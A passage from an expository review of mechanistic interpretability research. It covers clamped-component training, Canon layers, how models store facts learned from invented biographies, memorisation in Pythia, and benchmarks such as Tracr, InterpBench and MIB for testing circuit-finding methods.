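Testing checkpoints from a normal run would have missed this. When Singh and colleagues gave each of these checkpoints perfect matching and measured the remaining loss, copying also appeared to improve suddenly. Similarly, in the toy model, a grows suddenly in a normal run because its growth depends on b and c developing first. It would grow smoothly if they were already in place.

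Singh and colleagues first clamped the first layer's weights to those of a trained network. This helped the second layer much more when the trained network had started from the same random weights as the new one, because the second layer has to learn the directions in which the first writes its results. They therefore clamped activations instead, but this can also change more than intended. When they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning slowed severely, perhaps because some of these heads normally help with copying.

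The best evidence that the three subcircuits matter in ordinary training comes from changes to the data. Adding more kinds of character delayed the drop in the unclamped model, and in the clamped runs it slowed matching but not copying. Adding more labels also delayed the drop, though less consistently across random starting weights, and in the clamped runs it slowed copying but not matching.

### Building in a connection between neighbours

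An induction circuit needs a whole attention layer just to pass information from one token to the next. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what happens when the architecture provides this connection directly. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t−3)

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of a vector has its own weight. Canon layers can go before attention, inside attention, before the MLP, and inside the MLP. Using all four places adds about 0.5% to the parameters of a model the size of GPT-2 small. The ablated version is the model without Canon layers, trained from scratch on the same data.

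Natural text mixes many skills, and small differences in benchmark scores can come from the random seed alone. Allen-Zhu therefore used five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. The reasoning-depth task lists arrows between random names in shuffled order. Given C→B, A→C, B→D and D→A, the name three hops from A is D. Memorised facts can't help, and the model has to answer without writing down intermediate steps. The training questions cover every number of hops up to the maximum, so the model can learn the easy cases first.

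When trained on problems of up to eight hops, an ordinary transformer scored close to zero even at four hops, while one with Canon layers scored above 50 per cent at eight. On a harder version with up to 16 hops, where each name spans several tokens, the ordinary model failed completely and the Canon model reached high accuracy at 16.

Canon layers seem to do more than remove the need for the attention layer that links neighbouring tokens, or join the pieces of a name. Adding them to the first block alone gave only a small part of the improvement. In some runs, the two models also learned one-hop questions at nearly the same rate, but the Canon model was far better at questions with two or more hops.

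Allen-Zhu proposes that a model learns one hop at a time, and that its lower layers have to keep changing as it does. On this account, freezing a model that had mastered three hops and training new layers on top for the fourth would fail, because the frozen layers might have discarded information that only the fourth hop needs. Canon layers would give the training signal a short route back to both earlier tokens and lower layers. The learning curves fit this account but don't show the path the signal takes.

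Canon layers also helped considerably when their weights were random and fixed, so much of the benefit comes from having the connection at all. Allen-Zhu expects a transformer without them could reach comparable accuracy with enough data and training, and presents the results as differences in learning speed.

### What carried over to natural text

Little of this was visible at first in ordinary training. In standard transformers with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, Canon layers gave no improvement clearly larger than the variation between seeds. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 16 transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of a better corpus. The Canon model had the higher average over 13 benchmarks in all eight matched pairs. At 8 billion parameters, it scored 62.4 on MMLU, a broad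 test of knowledge and problem solving, compared with 60.6 for the ordinary model. It matched the ordinary model's final score with about 28 per cent fewer training tokens.

The Canon models also differed in applying rotary position encoding, the usual way of marking word order in these models, to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. The large runs therefore test the two changes together.

The most striking synthetic result, that Canon layers deepen reasoning, also couldn't be tested in models trained on natural text. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3 per cent accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, and the smaller ones stayed close to chance. Models with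 and without Canon layers did too little two-hop reasoning to show whether the layers deepen it.

Accuracy did improve on looking up a single stated birth year. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text around the statements, it rose from 39.8 to 93.1 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters. But these prompts can run slightly past the 4,096-token context used in training, and the synthetic work showed that using less rotary encoding helps with longer inputs, so part of this gain may not come from the new connections.

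### When the remaining parts adapt

The main objection to all these experiments is that the parts still being trained adapt. Training therefore produces a different model from the one the researcher set out to explain, and it may solve the task in a different way.

A model that succeeds without a part may have learned a workaround, so its success doesn't show that a normal model makes no use of that part. Singh and colleagues clamped a second-layer head so that it attended only to the *wrong* label. The network still learned the task, by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. Networks trained normally on five labels didn't develop this circuit. The models that Dong and colleagues trained may likewise have arranged their embeddings around whatever their random heads computed.

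However, a test of what a model needs in order to learn should let the rest of the model adapt. If the model learns the task by any route, the missing part was not necessary. If it fails, that is evidence that the part was needed, because the other parts could adapt during training and still didn't compensate. When a part is removed after training, the other weights can't adapt, so a drop in performance may only mean that they were tuned to work with that part. Both conclusions about learning still depend on the model's size and the amount of training, as the Canon results show.

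Because of unfamiliar activations and self-repair, a late ablation doesn't leave the original computation intact either.

Researchers who freeze or clamp part of a model during training need further evidence from an ordinary model before applying their results to it. Singh and colleagues have some of this evidence, since the data changes that slowed learning in a clamped subcircuit also delayed learning in the unclamped network. Dong and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They found an induction head in a model with frozen queries and keys, which shows that such a model can arrive at a familiar mechanism, but not how much training those weights contributes to a standard model's heads.

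## Facts in language models trained on invented biographies

GPT-2 XL can state that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but nobody knows which training sentences it learned this from. It may draw on descriptions of the building, or it may have seen nearly the same question and answer on a quiz page. Causal tracing and model editing can't distinguish these cases, because both start from the trained model. Researchers can distinguish them by training a model on invented facts and writing every text in which those facts appear.

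An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. The employer determined the city of work, and everything else was random. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

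They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights from scratch on the biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included biographies of the second half but no questions about them, so the model could answer correctly only by using what it had learned from the biographies.

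### Reciting and answering

When trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33 per cent, which always came directly after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, did no better.

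Varying the text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Only the text changed between these runs, so its variety caused the improvement. The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about the first half into the training data from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the test questions even with one biography per person.

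### What the model attaches a fact to

To find out why a model could recite biographies but not answer questions about them, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the last layer's activations at several points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person in the standard order, a probe for the employer was right about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name. Its accuracy there rose to nearly 100 per cent. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

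A model that always sees the sentences of a biography in the same order can predict the employer from the birth date and city, without linking it to the name. The 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities make about 13.4 million combinations, so date and city alone identify more than 99 per cent of the 100,000 people. The model can learn that whoever was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996 works for Meta, but this doesn't help it answer a question that gives only a name. Shuffling the sentences makes this shortcut unreliable, because the employer sometimes comes before the birth date or city.

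A second probe was given only the person's name. Its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the test questions across the different kinds of training text. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation well.

How the model stores a fact about one person also depends on the training data about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

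Causal tracing showed that the last token of the subject was decisive for recalling facts in GPT-2 XL. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that this may partly reflect how varied web text is, since a model can memorise every sentence about a person without the facts being readable from its activations at the person's name. The comparison is loose because the probes were applied to the last layer, while the tracing effect peaked in the middle layers.

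### Two bits per parameter

In a later paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much such a model can store. They count a fact in bits, so an employer drawn at random from 263 companies is worth about 8 bits. Their measure is

bits per parameter = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, P the number of parameters, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations. The model's loss is p₁ on a name and p₂ on a person's attributes. If the model gives the correct attributes a probability of 1, p₂ is zero and each person contributes log₂ S₀, or 47.6 bits. Each halving of that probability reduces the person's contribution by one bit.

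Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on names is ln N, where N is the number of people. With 100,000 people, each name accounts for log₂(1,600), or 10.6 bits, of information. The facts about the whole population total about 5.8 million bits, which would take 2.9 million parameters to store at two bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Reaching 2 bits depends on the model seeing each fact about 1,000 times, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not lower the figure, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7.

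A model's capacity for facts also depends on the rest of its training data. When seven eighths of the text described people who hardly ever reappeared, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography limited the drop to a factor of two. When the other text instead kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people, capacity did not fall.

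Other measurements give different numbers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, using random data with no pattern to learn. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows linearly with model size. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, with extensive tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The width needed to memorise all the facts grew only logarithmically with the number of facts.

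The total number of parameters in the experiments of Basareh and colleagues grows faster than this, because every entity has its own token and learned vector. The embedding table therefore grows with the dataset and can hold much of the information. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, in contrast, use the same 3,275 tokens however many people there are.

A model may also use capacity on the same fact twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a test with 15,000 invented people, enough to strain the model's capacity. Accuracy on biographies was 83.8 per cent when the model trained on biographies alone. It fell to 18.8 per cent when the same facts also appeared as questions and answers, although the model answered nearly all the questions correctly. If the model had stored each fact once for both formats, adding the second format should have reduced biography accuracy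 much less.

### The plateau before recall

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tracked how recall developed during training. They trained an eight-layer transformer on similar biographies, written afresh each time from 25 templates per attribute. For each person, they reserved five templates per attribute for testing, so the model couldn't score well by reciting a sentence from training.

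They compared the model's loss with the lowest loss achievable from the frequency of each attribute alone, without information about individuals. For a major chosen uniformly at random from 100, this baseline is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The loss quickly fell to the baseline and plateaued there. The model began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

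Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was slowly learning where to attend. To test this, they trained a reference model and saved it at several stages. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but throughout training they replaced its attention patterns with those that one saved version produced on the same text. The rest of the new model learned as usual.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from late in the plateau helped more than those from its beginning. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the reference model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "is a native of", and little to the name.

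Training corrects an error by tracing it back through the connections that produced it. If the position that predicts "Shanghai" hardly attends to the person's name, little of the correction reaches the computation at the name, where the model could learn to link the name to the city.

Both models were trained on the same biographies, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation for the plateau. The experiment is good evidence that a model must attend to the name before it can learn facts about people efficiently. It is weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. The patch fixed where each head attends, but the matrices that determine what a head copies were still being trained and could have stored facts too. The reference model was also trained on the same people, so its later attention patterns might contain some information about them. A reference model trained on other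 people would test this.

The plateau may partly explain the celebrity effect. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, probably because the model can learn where to attend from the common names and then apply this to rare ones. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards also increased how much the model had learned by the end.

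When they fine-tuned a finished model on facts about new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small MLP without any attention showed the same collapse on a toy task. They conclude that the new facts mainly overwrite old ones in the MLPs. This is plausible, but stable attention patterns again don't rule out changes in what the attention heads copy.

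### Inserting new text into a pretrained model's training

Researchers can also control a small part of the data and leave the rest natural. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training two versions of saved checkpoints of Pythia, whose training data is public. They trained the control model on the original data and the treatment model on the same data with new 256-token passages inserted at fixed intervals. The passages came from news, code and other texts published after the original data was collected.

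Much of the apparent memorisation was ordinary language modelling. In the 160-million-parameter model, the control correctly predicted about a quarter of the "memorised" tokens, although it had not been trained on the passages. Later checkpoints, which are better language models, memorised longer stretches, and passages with shuffled tokens were harder for most checkpoints to memorise.

Having two nearly identical models allowed Huang and colleagues to patch activations from one into the other. They gave the control model the treatment model's activations at one layer and checked whether it produced the next memorised token. To see whether an MLP's own weights had to change for this, they calculated

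R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p_out is the success rate when the control receives the treatment MLP's output, p_in is the rate when it receives only the input and uses its own MLP weights, and p_none is the baseline rate when it receives neither. If the rates were 50, 35 and 10 per cent (invented figures), R would be 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. The control's unchanged weights, given the treatment MLP's input, would then produce most of the gain that comes from receiving its output.

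R was above 50 per cent for most MLP and attention layers. It was only about 30 per cent for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention in layers 1 and 4, so these layers are the most likely to hold information specific to the passages. Patching a single layer almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row, which suggests that no single layer's state contains a whole passage.

Huang and colleagues also froze parts of the model during the extra training. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, a model that could change only its MLPs memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80 per cent as many as a fully trainable one. When it appeared once in every 50,000, neither training only the MLPs nor training only the attention heads was enough. They conclude that MLPs are strictly necessary for this kind of memorisation, while attention can mostly reuse what it has already learned.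 But the attention heads contain only 17 per cent of the model's weights, compared with 35 per cent for the MLPs, so training them alone gave the model less capacity for memorising.

### Are MLPs where the facts are?

The frozen-attention result fits the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues that MLPs store facts and attention moves them. But that result is about reciting passages, and the biography experiments show that a model can recite a text without being able to answer questions about it.

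*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests fact storage more directly. Replacing a transformer's MLP with one that held different facts made the model give the new answers more than 99 per cent of the time. An MLP can therefore serve as a replaceable store. To get this result, however, the researchers had to remove the residual connections and fix the matrices that determine what attention copies, among other changes, whereas an ordinary transformer can also store facts outside the MLP.

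Allen-Zhu and Li showed that transformers can store facts without MLP layers. They trained models with no MLPs on invented biographies, and after 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models, whose weights are mostly in attention, stored about as many bits per parameter as standard ones. MLPs make up about two thirds of the weights in a GPT-2 layer, so a model without them is smaller and stores less in total.

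With 100 exposures, removing the MLPs reduced the figure by a factor of more than 1.5. MLPs therefore seem to help a model learn facts it sees less often, even though attention can store them given enough repetition. This might partly explain why Dong and colleagues' models memorised far fewer random pairs when their MLPs were frozen. The conclusion that MLPs are strictly necessary may therefore hold for brief additional training of an existing model but not for training from scratch.

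The controlled experiments give less support to the idea that facts are stored in particular middle layers. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy much more knowledge than that layer's proportional share. They compare the layers to a combination lock, but did not publish the details of the experiment. As with other ablations after training, the damage doesn't show that the lost facts were stored in the removed layer.

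### What templates and invented people leave out

In the invented biographies, a person's name is unrelated to their other attributes. Real names are correlated with attributes such as birthplace, so a pretrained model can often make a good guess at where someone was born even if that person wasn't in its training data. Real attributes also depend on one another, sources contradict each other, and a single sentence may state several facts or only imply one. Biographies written from templates have none of these complications, so the clean separation found in models trained on them, between people the model has learned about and people it hasn't, may not appear in models trained on real text.

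The main effects persist when the biographies are worded more naturally. Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama model write the biographies and add irrelevant details. Adding celebrities to this version still raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. However, the people and their attributes were still random.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of control to larger models and real web text. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted biographies, book passages and test questions. They randomly chose how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. The inserted material made up at most 0.08 per cent of the tokens.

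Models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger collection. They could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. The effect of 100 exposures therefore depends on how much other text the model reads and when the exposures occur, so an exposure count from a small biography experiment can't be applied directly to a pretrained model.

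## Testing interpretability methods on models with a known mechanism

Researchers who train a model on invented biographies know every fact they taught it, but not the steps it uses to recall one. Those steps are also unknown in pretrained models, so when Wang and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small, they had no known correct circuit to compare it with. Developers of automatic circuit-finding methods have nevertheless often evaluated their methods against circuits identified by hand. This comparison counts a real connection as an error if the hand-identified circuit lacks it.

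Some researchers therefore build models whose mechanism they know in advance, and check whether a method can find it.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, and the other selects positions by a rule and averages their values, as an attention head does.

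One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the first step marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second step averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler represents this program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It translates the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, and assigns both to layers. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Finally, the compiler writes out the weight matrices. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: twelve for the input, one for the marks and one for the answer. Because the averaging is known to happen in the attention head, an interpretability method that attributes it to an MLP has produced a wrong result.

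Compiled models don't closely resemble trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but parts of the model that did nothing before compression still do nothing after it. A method can therefore look good simply because the parts outside the circuit are easy to rule out.

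### Training a model to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (2024) kept the known circuits but trained new transformers to implement them. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used an existing method to assign each step of a program to a part of the transformer. During training, they replaced one part's value with its value from another input and made the corresponding swap in the program. The training loss penalized differences between the transformer's output and the program's.

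This method never tests parts with no assigned step. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one head does this correctly, while a spare head adds x and another subtracts x. The two spare heads cancel, so the model passes every test on the assigned head, but replacing the output of either spare head would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in the spare parts during training and penalise any change in the output. Spare parts often affected the answer in models trained without this penalty, but had little effect in models trained with it.

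Of the collection's 86 models, 85 have circuits taken from compiled programs, and the last has a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. The models' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained models. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the parts that the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC rejected, the effect on accuracy was also closer to that in normally trained models than it was for compiled models.

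Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits in these models may not be entirely accurate. Replacing the outputs of components outside the intended circuit with their averages did not affect the model's behavior, but setting them to zero did. A likely explanation is that the training penalty allows such a component to add the same constant whatever the input, which averaging preserves and zeroing removes.

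InterpBench scored five methods on 16 of its models by how well each ranked the circuit's connections above all others. ACDC did significantly better than plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which relies on a single gradient. It also beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time. The two methods had scored about the same in earlier tests on a few tasks, including compiled models. EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses gradients at several points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

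Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as an easy test, so they think a method that fails it should not be trusted on large models. But they also found that the gradients in the benchmark's models are very small, perhaps because training continued until the models passed every intervention. Gradient methods may therefore have done worse on the benchmark than they would on ordinary models.

### Eight active neurons per layer

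The InterpBench models each perform one small task, so they say little about methods for finding features in natural text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations can affect the output for any one token:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

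TopK keeps the eight largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each neuron has a key, the row of V_in that determines which inputs activate it, and a value, the column of V_out that it adds to the residual stream.

We know less about the units of this model than about those of a compiled program. By construction, every MLP output is a sum of at most eight value vectors, and we know what those vectors are. But nobody decided what each neuron should respond to or how neurons should work together, so Korznikov and colleagues had to test whether the neurons have recognisable meanings.

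For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used only this description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Its accuracy was 0.866 for the model with a limit on active neurons, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss, which has no such limit, and 0.667 for a dense model with as many neurons as the limited model. The limit therefore raised accuracy much more than the extra width did.

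Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. It kept 95 per cent of that probability with all but 11 MLP neurons set to zero. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95 per cent of the original probability, and the median size was 12.

Each of these circuits covers a single prompt on which the model was already confident. The circuits list only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what attention does. Zeroing the 11 neurons in the "eat" circuit left the answer with a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can partly support it.

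The known value vectors can be used to test two popular methods for finding features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an MLP's output as a sum of a few learned vectors, while a transcoder predicts that output from the MLP's input. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the model's third MLP, with as many learned features as the MLP has neurons. They matched each true value vector to the learned vector with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities.

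| | Similarity to true value vectors | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 1.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 | 3.8% |

The transcoder's lead doesn't seem to depend on having the same form as the MLP it imitates. It kept that lead when Korznikov and colleagues broke the match by changing the number of active features or the way of selecting them. The autoencoder failed even though its central assumption, that the outputs are sparse sums of a fixed set of vectors, holds exactly in this model. A low reconstruction error evidently doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right vectors. The transcoder's result is also far from perfect, since a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

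The model can also be used to study how neurons lose their separate meanings. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

### Few weights instead of few neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

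They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when they replaced everything else with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text.

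The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, each a single neuron or channel, and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects the mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

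Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than finding a small circuit alone, because the circuit led to a prediction about inputs that nobody had used to find it.

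This approach produces a model whose mechanism should be easier to find, but unlike Tracr, it doesn't supply that mechanism in advance. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. They say that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

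Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and each MLP. The training aimed to make the output match the dense model's when one model starts the computation and the other finishes it.

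The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply, although the string had opened with a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The results show that the bridge can carry a meaningful change from one model to the other, but not that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit, since the added signal may have acted through a dormant pathway.

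### A benchmark for pretrained models

Researchers can still compare methods on pretrained models by using the same tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The first part of the benchmark tests circuit-finding methods. It measures the faithfulness of a circuit C as

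f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every part ablated, and m is a difference between two answers' logits. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits ranging from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and measure how far the resulting curve lies from 1. A method therefore can't win by choosing a convenient circuit size.

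They also trained a model of the InterpBench kind, with a known indirect object circuit. The scores for that task allow a comparison between the two kinds of test:

| Method | Known circuit: ranking score (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from 1 (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B: distance from 1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
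| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs did best on average across all tasks and pretrained models. But four methods have nearly the same faithfulness scores in GPT-2 small, while their scores on the model with a known circuit range from 0.28 to 0.81. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models, but they suggest that a method can find faithful circuits in one model and still rank the true connections badly in another.

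Patching each connection measures that connection's effect exactly, so the method's poor score on the known circuit is surprising. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and it may also miss interactions between connections. Plain EAP did better here than on InterpBench, but the known-circuit column is based on a single model.

The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find one variable of a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If we replace its "carry" signal with the signal from 30 + 47, which has no carry, it should answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

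The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions in the residual stream that have the predicted effect when their values are replaced. For the position of the right answer in science questions, DAS averaged 76 per cent accuracy over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 63 per cent for selecting ordinary dimensions of the residual stream and 54 per cent for selecting features from a sparse autoencoder. DAS has an advantage because it optimizes its directions for the same measure that the benchmark uses, though the scores come from separate test examples.

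No method found a convincing carry signal. Results were at chance in Gemma, and DAS averaged 52 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The methods may have missed a signal, but the results also fit evidence that language models add by combining waves or rules of thumb instead of carrying.

### Many explanations for one small network

An explanation that scores well on any of these measures has passed a causal test, but other, incompatible explanations may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this with networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

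They first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

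They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry their variables. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways to assign their variables to neurons. This test used the same swaps as the interchange interventions in MIB.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

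Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on Pythia suggests that circuits in large language models are no more nearly unique, even though these models learn far more than four tasks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical reason, proving that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist for the same task. For example, suppose four parts of a model add 3, 2, 1 and −3 to the right answer's lead, for a total of 3. The first part alone gives a lead of 3, and so do the second and third together, but these two circuits share no parts. A model with thousands of parts has vastly more such coincidences.

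In pretrained models, whether more than one group of neurons can produce the same answer seems to depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that were enough to produce an answer and tested every subset of each group, in three model families. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

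Different circuits may still implement the same mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded for their copying task. In contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make in a circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

DAS can only rotate a layer's activations before it looks for a variable. Some researchers would like to allow more flexible maps, because a model may not store every variable along straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few mild assumptions, if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task perfectly, so a fit can't show which algorithm the network uses.

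The result depends mainly on two of these assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can then make the network appear to implement the algorithm by recovering the whole input from the activation, computing the algorithm's answer itself, and choosing an activation that makes the network give that answer.

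Sutter and colleagues tested how well different maps could fit an algorithm to Pythia models processing indirect object sentences. The algorithm's single variable records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. A flexible map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly even to untrained models with random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

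The theorem is a new version of an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system can count as carrying out almost any computation. Philosophers had hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the system to respond correctly to interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that Sutter and colleagues' result holds even with this requirement.

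### Ways to narrow the choice

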